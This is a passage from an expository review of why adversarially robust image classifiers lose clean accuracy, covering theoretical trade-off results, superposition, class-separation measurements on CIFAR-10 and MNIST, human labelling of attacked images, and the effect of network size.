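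Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. They also make a weaker claim that does not need this assumption. Even if a better solution exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose that part under adversarial training. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, but the loss could shrink as networks learn to get more from robust features. Whether a perfect robust classifier is possible depends on how far apart the classes lie. Accordingly, Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), states the trade-off only for some distributions and lists as an open question whether robust training can keep useful non-robust features.

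The accuracies from the robust training set do not settle the question either. A network trained on that set reached 85.40%, almost ten points below standard training on the original images. Most of this drop comes from rebuilding the images, since the control set, rebuilt from a standard network's features, reached 87.68%, only 2.28 points higher. Adversarial training on the original images reached 90.83%, so the robust set does not preserve everything a robust network can use.

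The theorem can also be turned around to estimate how reliable the strong feature would have to be. Rearranging the limit gives

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{robust accuracy} + \text{clean error}}$$

The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, which would require p to be at least 77%. The transformer Wu and colleagues trained for the same budget has 95.76% and 74.97%, which raises the minimum to about 95%. These are only rough analogies, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and far more complicated features, but they suggest that the large gaps of early robust networks were bigger than the data made necessary.

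The analogy also fails because real robust networks lose some clean accuracy without becoming fully robust. In the artificial dataset, a classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy once it stops using the weak features, but Wu and colleagues' transformer still loses almost 21 points under attack. This is perhaps because real features range from very fragile to fairly robust instead of falling into two groups.

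Non-robust features can also cause errors on clean images. *Natural Jammers* identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. Any two classifiers that make different mistakes will produce some images like this, so their existence alone is weak evidence for that explanation. But if the explanation is right, the clean-accuracy gap is the share of images a robust network gets wrong because it ignores non-robust features, minus the share it gets right for the same reason.

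### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features. A layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause only small errors, which the network can suppress with a threshold.

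An attacker can make many small errors add up. When feature i has activation aᵢ, it changes the reading of feature j by aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩, where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ is the overlap between the two features' directions. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of their activations by 0.1. Each feature changes the target's reading by only 0.005, but together they change it by 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at every layer. The features involved may have nothing to do with the class the attacker wants, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

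Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per neuron. In a direct comparison, the non-robust network had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one.

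The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Nobody can yet control superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several ℓ2 budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. This shows at most that robustness affects superposition in real networks, not that superposition makes them vulnerable.

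On this theory, robust networks lose clean accuracy because they have less capacity for the task. Superposition lets a network store more features, so a network that has to reduce superposition can store fewer. The remedy would be a larger network, whereas in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, no network of any size can avoid the loss. The mislabelled-image experiments are consistent with both accounts. Gorton and Lewis can explain them by saying that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from.

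Both mechanisms may operate together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. It proposes that this happens because attacks on these features raise the training loss and because they interfere more with other features than the ones the models keep. A network that drops non-robust features has fewer left to store, so its superposition would fall even if superposition had not caused the vulnerability. The autoencoder results fit this explanation equally well.

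*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to overlapping features, but leaves open whether networks merely suppress interference or use it. If they use it, removing it might reduce accuracy even in a network with room for every feature.

### A loss that remains with unlimited data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a version of the trade-off for a family of tasks instead of a single dataset. The network is a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. It receives clean labelled examples of a new task and one unlabelled example, and predicts the missing label without changing its weights. In each task, the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how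 noisy the features are. A random rotation makes every task different. The attacker may move the unlabelled example by a limited Euclidean distance, smaller than the length of μ.

For these tasks, the best classifiers are weighted sums of the features. Before the rotation, the best weights for clean and for attacked examples are

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

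where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If the features are independent, feature i has weight μᵢ/λᵢ in the clean classifier and μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) in the robust one, where λᵢ is its variance. A feature with a small mean and very little noise gets a large weight in the clean classifier. Adding τ reduces that weight sharply, because an attacker can easily overcome the small mean.

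In a simple example with two features, one has mean 2 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, and the clean classifier gives them weights of 2 and 20. Its clean accuracy is 99.8%, but an attack of length 1.02 reduces its accuracy to almost zero. The best robust classifier against that attack has τ = 1 and weights of 1 and about 0.2. Its robust accuracy is 84.1%, and its clean accuracy falls to 97.9%. Like real robust networks, it both loses clean accuracy and remains partly vulnerable, a combination that the strong-feature rule of Tsipras and colleagues does not show.

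Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep, adversarially trained transformer loses clean accuracy, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in each, exactly when the budget is above zero and a number r is at least 2. For independent features, r is the number of different variances among the features that carry information about the label. (In general, it is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ for which μ has a nonzero component in the eigenspace.) If all the informative features have the same variance, r is 1. Adding τ then shrinks every weight by the same factor, which doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. In a 2019 analysis of normal distributions, Ilyas and colleagues found a related mechanism, in which vulnerability came from a mismatch between the shape of the data and the attacker's way of measuring distance.

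Almost any real dataset meets the condition, because its informative features have different amounts of noise. But the theorem guarantees only that some accuracy is lost, and the amount may be tiny. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs. These experiments used limited data, so we can't tell from them how much clean accuracy would still be lost with unlimited data.

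The theorem also depends on normal distributions, which extend indefinitely in every direction, so the two classes always overlap and even the best classifier makes some mistakes on clean examples. If any two photographs of different classes differ by more than twice the largest change the attacker can make, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists, and neither Kumano's theorem nor that of Tsipras and colleagues applies.

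## Do the classes of CIFAR-10 overlap at the perturbation size used?

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn a cat photograph and a dog photograph into the same image if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16/255, or about 0.063 on the 0–1 scale. No classifier could then label both correctly under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for such pairs in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) and found none. For every training and test image, they located the nearest training image with a different label by ℓ∞ distance.

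The closest pair of differently labelled training images is 0.212 apart, or 54/255. The closest test image is 0.220 from a training image of another class. Both distances are more than three times 0.063. An attacker would need a budget of 27/255 to make the closest training pair meet. Yang and colleagues repeated the search on three other datasets, and also on all four datasets with randomly assigned labels. The table gives the smallest distances between training images.

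| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The true-label figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels, including one photograph labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

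### A perfect classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues showed how to construct a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for budget r when classes are at least 2r apart. If X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images that belong to class i, the classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big)$$

Suppose that no two possible images from different classes were closer than the closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 54/255 apart. An unmodified cat image would then be at distance zero from the cat class and at least 54/255 from every other class. After an attack of 8/255, it would be at most 8/255 from the cat class and at least 46/255 from the others, so a classifier that picks the nearest class would still label it a cat. This classifier would be robust because its scores are locally Lipschitz,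 meaning that they change slowly as the image changes.

The construction needs every image in each class, and the 50,000 training images are a tiny part of that set. A new photograph of a cat is not at distance zero from the training cats, and pixel distance gives little help in deciding what it shows. On average, a test image is 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class. The figure is 0.475 when labels are assigned at random, which makes the "other classes" essentially a random nine-tenths of the training set. Images of other classes are therefore barely farther away than images in general.

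CIFAR-10 also passes the separation test with random labels, since the separation of 0.125 is still about twice the required 0.063. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier for these particular images would therefore exist even with random labels. The measurement shows that 60,000 photographs are far apart in a 3,072-dimensional space, which is a much weaker claim than that cats are far from dogs.

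Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-10 with access to the test images and their labels to check that a neural network could represent such a classifier. It reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. This rules out any conflict among the images themselves, but doesn't show that a network can be as accurate on images it wasn't trained on.

### Why trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues then compared existing training methods on smoothness and generalisation. To measure smoothness, they found the largest change in a network's output relative to the size of the perturbation for each test image, then averaged over the images. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

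| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Output change (lower is smoother) | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 99.78% | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% |

(β is the weight that TRADES gives to keeping predictions stable under attack.) The standard network is far too sensitive to be robust. The adversarially trained one is much smoother and correctly classifies about 93% of the *training* images under attack, which would be impossible if many of them overlapped. It does much worse on new images, where its robust accuracy falls by 50 points and its clean accuracy by 16.

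They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth or make it smooth but worse at generalising. With β = 3, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%, but clean accuracy was still more than seven points below the standard network's. The experiment therefore supports their diagnosis of poor generalisation but doesn't show that better regularisation can close the gap.

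The separation distance also does not show how large the training perturbations should be. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), a study of random corruptions, reports that CIFAR-10 networks had the best overall accuracy when trained with perturbations smaller than a fifth of the class separation distance.

### Estimates of the unavoidable error

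If some images did conflict, the conflicts would set a minimum robust error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) showed how to calculate it for two classes. The method links every pair of differently labelled images that an attacker could make identical, then finds the largest set of links in which no image appears twice. Any classifier must fail on at least one image in each of these pairs. With 2,000 images per class and 100 such pairs, a classifier would make at least 100 errors in 4,000, or 2.5%. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to any number of classes.

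On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the closest pair of training images from different classes is too far apart to be linked, so the minimum error for the training set is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues described the two classes they tested as very well separated in the ℓ∞ measure and concentrated on ℓ2 attacks instead.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reached a very different answer, estimating that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They started from the Bayes error, which remains even for the best possible classifier because some images could belong to more than one class. They spread the probability of each image evenly over all its permitted perturbations and calculated how much the classes then overlapped.

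A ceiling of 67.49% at 8/255 would be hard to reconcile with the 74.97% robust accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured for their transformer, although the figures do not strictly contradict each other because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 images themselves do not overlap at this budget, so any overlap must come from assumptions about the images between them. Nobody can check those assumptions directly in 3,072 dimensions, so the ceiling is much less certain than the measured distances.

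### What people see in the attacked images

People can judge whether an attacked image still shows its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label each of the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model misclassified, and to mark their confidence as low or high. They gave the same task to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

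On average, the human raters recognised about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. Assuming people would also recognise all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the plateau that the team's scaling laws predict for neural networks. GPT-4 recognised 1,160 of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

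The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. The researchers called 39% of these deceptive because most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added what looked like features of a bird, a deer or a dog to pictures of something else. The rest of the invalid images were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object of the right class. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for humans from 90.46% to 96.46%.

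All three raters belonged to the research team, so they knew the dataset and probably the hypothesis. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise even before the attack. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If that means percentage points, the attack caused roughly 660 of the average rater's 954 errors, and the other 300 or so would have happened anyway. The raters saw the clean versions second, which may have made them easier to recognise and exaggerated the attack's effect.

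Other choices make the human estimate too high. The raters never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right, and some of those may have become unrecognisable. The attack was also aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at human vision would presumably cause people to make more errors.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports an anecdote that points the same way. A lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of classes, and chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are weak evidence, but they came from a different kind of defence.

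### How separated classes can still overlap

When a change of 8/255 makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, a picture that people would call a dog lies within 8/255 of that photograph. The distances Yang and colleagues measured do not rule this out, because the altered picture is not in CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that their samples cannot establish how far apart the classes are once all possible images are included, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test set.

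In MNIST, the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so the dataset easily passes the separation test at a budget of 0.3. Yet Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed which digit people saw without exceeding that budget. Their program took a digit, found the closest image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a success when at least 70% agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at 0.4, 88% changed class.

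A robust model is supposed to keep its answer for any change within the budget, so it gets these digits wrong by human standards. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. They tested a model mathematically guaranteed to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. On the 100 digits from the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee was correct, but it covered images whose class had changed.

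A network could therefore, in principle, score above the estimated human accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, because the benchmark always uses the original label. A network that could tell that a dog-like picture had started as a horse would earn credit for answering "horse". The MNIST model did something similar. Tramèr and colleagues attribute its success to overly robust features, which, unlike non-robust ones, survive large perturbations. These features predict the label in a tidy dataset but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

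For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that perturbations of 25/255 reliably fool people and that perturbations of 32/255 can turn one class into another. These are about three and four times the usual budget of 8/255, so they provide little evidence about perturbations of that size. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses large, visible changes. A CIFAR-10 model kept its correct answer on every altered image, while a separate recognition model was right on only about 49%, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the CIFAR-10 model. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. Excessive invariance therefore occurs on CIFAR-10 too, but only the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues estimates how often perturbations within the usual budget change the class.

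### Redefining robust error

Even if a perturbation leaves the most likely class unchanged, it can make that class less certain. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that adversarial training handles this badly. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of each class given image x, and q(y|x) for the network's estimate. The usual robust error, and their replacement for it, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), are

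$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big] \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where x′ is any image within the budget and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when they match.

Suppose a photograph has a 95% chance of showing a horse, and a blurrier version within the perturbation budget has only a 60% chance. The usual error penalises a network for predicting 60% on the blurrier version, because the target is still 95%. Even a classifier that output the true probabilities for every picture would have a positive error, and training would push it towards overconfident predictions. SCORE compares the network's predictions with the true probabilities for the altered picture, so that classifier has zero error,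 and accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for CIFAR-10, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if a proper distance D replaces KL in both formulas, then

$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error therefore lowers an upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below C, however, the lower limit starts to rise, and further training makes the network too smooth. In practice they replaced KL with squared error, which satisfies a similar bound, and stopped training early.

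| Network and training images | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images | Squared error, β = 3 | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 1 million generated images | KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
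| WideResNet-70-16, 1 million generated images | Squared error, β = 3 | 89.01% | 63.35% |

All six networks used TRADES, and clean accuracy rose by about two points or more with almost no change in robustness. The new loss accounts for only part of this gain. With squared error and β = 6, the WideResNet-28-10 averaged 86.64% clean accuracy, 0.67 points above the KL version. Most of the remaining gain came from lowering β to 3. Without TRADES, switching the ResNet-18 to squared error lowered clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.13% and raised robust accuracy by a point.

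The improvements also don't prove that uncertain labels caused the original loss of clean accuracy, since squared error changes training in other ways. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class never changes within the perturbation budget, which is false for the deceptive images. They acknowledge that some trade-off remains when training data are limited. The clean accuracy of their ResNet-18 is still more than nine points below the 93.02% that Bunzel reports for a standard one.

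### How much of the clean-accuracy gap can overlap explain?

Overlap affects robust accuracy much more directly than clean accuracy. If images of a cat and a dog are between 8/255 and 16/255 apart, a classifier can resist every attack on the cat and still label the unmodified dog correctly, though it will mislabel the dog under some attacks. Resisting every attack on the cat forces a clean error only if the two images are within 8/255 of each other, because the unmodified dog is then one of the permitted attacks on the cat. The closest pair of training images from different classes is almost seven times that far apart.

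Invalid images account for 727 of the 2,629 robust errors (about 28%) made by the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. They do not directly explain any of its 632 clean errors, because the clean test set contains no attacked images. Results on MNIST also suggest that a perturbation budget large enough to change an image's class need not reduce clean accuracy. The standard network and all the robust models that Tramèr and colleagues tested agreed with people on 99% of clean digits.

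Overlap could still lower clean accuracy through its effect on training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step training attack to a picture of a horse, and the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. A network trained to label such pictures "horse" may learn to misclassify real dogs. The researchers did not measure how often this happens or how much it lowers clean accuracy.

Later models nevertheless limit how large the effect can be. Overlap depends on the images and the budget, so it is the same for every network. At 8/255, Wu and colleagues' transformer is 3.74 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model, so overlap cannot force a classifier with that much measured robustness to lose more than this. The best network trained without additional images, a WideResNet-34-20, is less robust than the transformer and 9.66 points less accurate on clean images.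 Overlap therefore did not force that difference, which is nearly all of the WideResNet's roughly ten-point gap.

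## How much of the loss comes from networks that are too small?

A robust network may also lose clean accuracy because it is too small to be both accurate and robust. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points on a plane. A straight line separates the points, but an ℓ∞ attacker can move each one anywhere within a small square around it. Wherever the line cuts through a square, the attacker can push that point to the wrong side. A robust boundary has to run between the squares, so it may need many bends, and a network needs more capacity to represent them.

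A network without that capacity can't be both accurate and robust. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could become accurate with standard training, but after PGD training they predicted the same class for every image.

### Widening a network tenfold

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a simple ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wide network has roughly a hundred times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer is proportional to its input width times its output width. The paper trained each network separately on clean images, images from a single-step attack and images from PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

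| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Single-step | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Single-step | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

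PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network and by 7.9 points in the wide one, so widening the network removed 5.4 points, or about 40% of the gap. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the ratio of clean errors. The simple PGD-trained network made 2.8 times as many as the same network with standard training, and the wide one made 2.6 times as many.

The training losses help to explain the remaining gap. The simple network's loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the correct class on attacked training images, so it could not fit them. The wide network's loss of 0.0218 corresponds to about 98%. Like the networks of Yang and colleagues, it could fit its training images under attack but generalised poorly to new ones, although an even larger network might have generalised better.

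The networks trained on single-step attacks lost about five points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness to PGD. They classified images from the single-step attack more accurately than clean ones, because that attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to predict the label from them.

### Tasks where only complex classifiers are robust

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that too little capacity can create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when some classifier achieves both. In one example, each input is a long list of numbers, each either +1 or −1, and each number matches the label with probability 0.51. The low-capacity classifiers are linear, meaning they predict the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers.

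With 40,000 numbers, the plain sum averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse the answer. A slightly more complex classifier rounds each number back to +1 or −1 before adding. This undoes the attacker's changes, so the classifier is almost perfect with or without the attack.

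Linear classifiers have to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. One that uses a single number is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds three numbers is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs but only 13% under attack, because it is then right only when all three match the label. Adding more numbers raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy further. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier, linear or not, could avoid the trade-off.

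Nakkiran's other example shows that the difference in complexity can be very large. A standard classifier can read the label from one number in the input. The attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to calculate the label from the remaining numbers, which takes exponentially longer as the input grows. The erasable number is a non-robust feature, and a powerful enough classifier can do without it.

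Neither example shows that photographs behave this way. Rounding works because each number has only two possible values. MNIST comes close, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned to threshold them. CIFAR-10 pixel values are spread over 256 levels, so rounding cannot undo a change of 8/255 without destroying much of the picture.

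### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on network size that depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network f with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If its mean squared training error is below the noise level by a margin m, then with high probability

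$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves, and ≳ hides constants and logarithms. A small Lipschitz constant means that small perturbations have little effect.

The core of the proof, for a perfect fit to random labels of +1 and −1, takes three steps.

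1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, its outputs on random inputs cluster tightly around their average, so it rarely produces values as far apart as +1 and −1. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions.
3. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least √(nd/p).

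To keep its Lipschitz constant from growing with the data, a network needs on the order of nd parameters, where n is the number of training images and d is the number of input values per image. For CIFAR-10, this is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, less than a quarter of that, while WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16 exceed it with 186 million and 267 million. The clean-accuracy gap does not shrink sharply between the smallest and largest of these networks, though we might expect it to if size were the main obstacle.

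However, this comparison is very loose. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller number, the effective dimension, in place of 3,072. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same effective dimension, the threshold would be only two million parameters, fewer than any of these WideResNets has. Bubeck and Sellke also measure smoothness in ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞, though they expect a similar law to hold for ℓ∞.

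The first step assumes that the images cluster in a way called isoperimetry, which nobody has verified for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the law without this assumption. The law also needs noisy labels, because without noise a small, smooth and perfectly accurate classifier could exist. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives explicit constants, which show how much noise the proof requires. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, m must be at least 0.69. If the labels are +1 and −1, a network could reach that margin only if at least 22% of them were randomly flipped, far more noise than CIFAR-10 has. Better constants would relax this requirement, but for now the 154 million figure is a rough guide and not a proven minimum for CIFAR-10.

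A smooth fit to the training set also may not be accurate on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by constructing a function that stores every training image and places a smooth bump with the right label around each one. Like a classifier based on pixel distances, this function is of little use on new photographs. The nd threshold also rises with every image added to the training set, yet extra images improve the clean accuracy of a robust network of fixed size.

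### Larger networks trained on the same images

Three studies have measured the effect of size more directly. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2020) varied the width of a WideResNet-34. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) trained WideResNets with four depths and three widths. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) compared networks with between 26 and 267 million parameters. The table shows results for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10's own images.

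| Study | Change in network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Simple ResNet to ten times wider | 79.4% → 87.3% | 43.7% → 45.8% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-34-1 to 34-5 | 77.30% → 85.82% | 47.99% → 50.87% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-34-5 to 34-10 | 85.82% → 85.62% | 50.87% → 50.12% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 to 46-20 | 84.85% → 87.22% | 50.80% → 53.24% |
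| Peng and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 85.44% → 86.26% | 48.45% → 50.19% |

(The robust accuracies come from different attacks, PGD in the first three rows and stronger ones in the last two, so only changes within a row are comparable.)

Enlarging a very small network raises clean accuracy by about eight points. Beyond a width of five to ten, further enlargement adds between zero and about two and a half points. Gowal and colleagues report the most favourable result. The standard network in the original WideResNet paper reaches 96.00%, and their robust WideResNet-28-10 is 11.2 points below that, while their robust WideResNet-46-20 is 8.8 points below. Increasing both depth and width thus removed about a fifth of the gap, or less if a standard WideResNet-46-20 is also more accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10.

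Even that gain in clean accuracy is uncertain. Gowal and colleagues trained the WideResNet-28-10 ten times, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.20 points. They trained each larger network only twice and kept the copy with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images. The WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, so the 2.44-point gain in robust accuracy is much more certain.

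In their results, doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.3, averaged over the four depths. Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers raised them by 0.4 and 1.2 points, averaged over the three widths. Extra depth helped robustness about as much as extra width but did less for clean accuracy.

Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wider networks are also less stable under ordinary adversarial training. The share of test images on which an attack fails to change the network's prediction, right or wrong, fell from 66.48% at width 1 to 61.62% at width 10. This is consistent with the law of Bubeck and Sellke, which limits how smooth a small network can be but does not guarantee that training will make a large one smooth.

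A larger network can, however, be trained with more emphasis on robustness and lose less clean accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues doubled the weight given to the attack's damage in the training loss. At width 1, clean accuracy fell by 7.6 points and robust accuracy did not improve. At width 10, clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and accuracy under PGD rose from 50.12% to 55.78%. This is better evidence for the capacity explanation than the clean accuracies alone, because it shows that a wide network can gain robustness while losing much less clean accuracy. The wide network's clean accuracy was still only 85.41%.

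### Where the parameters go

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robustness. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained 125 versions of WideResNet-34-10, varying the number of blocks in each of its three stages. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The most robust version had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and used about half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Removing capacity from the early stages generally reduced robustness, while removing some from the last stage increased it. *GRAPE* (2026) draws on this result to argue that total parameter count alone does not explain robust capacity.

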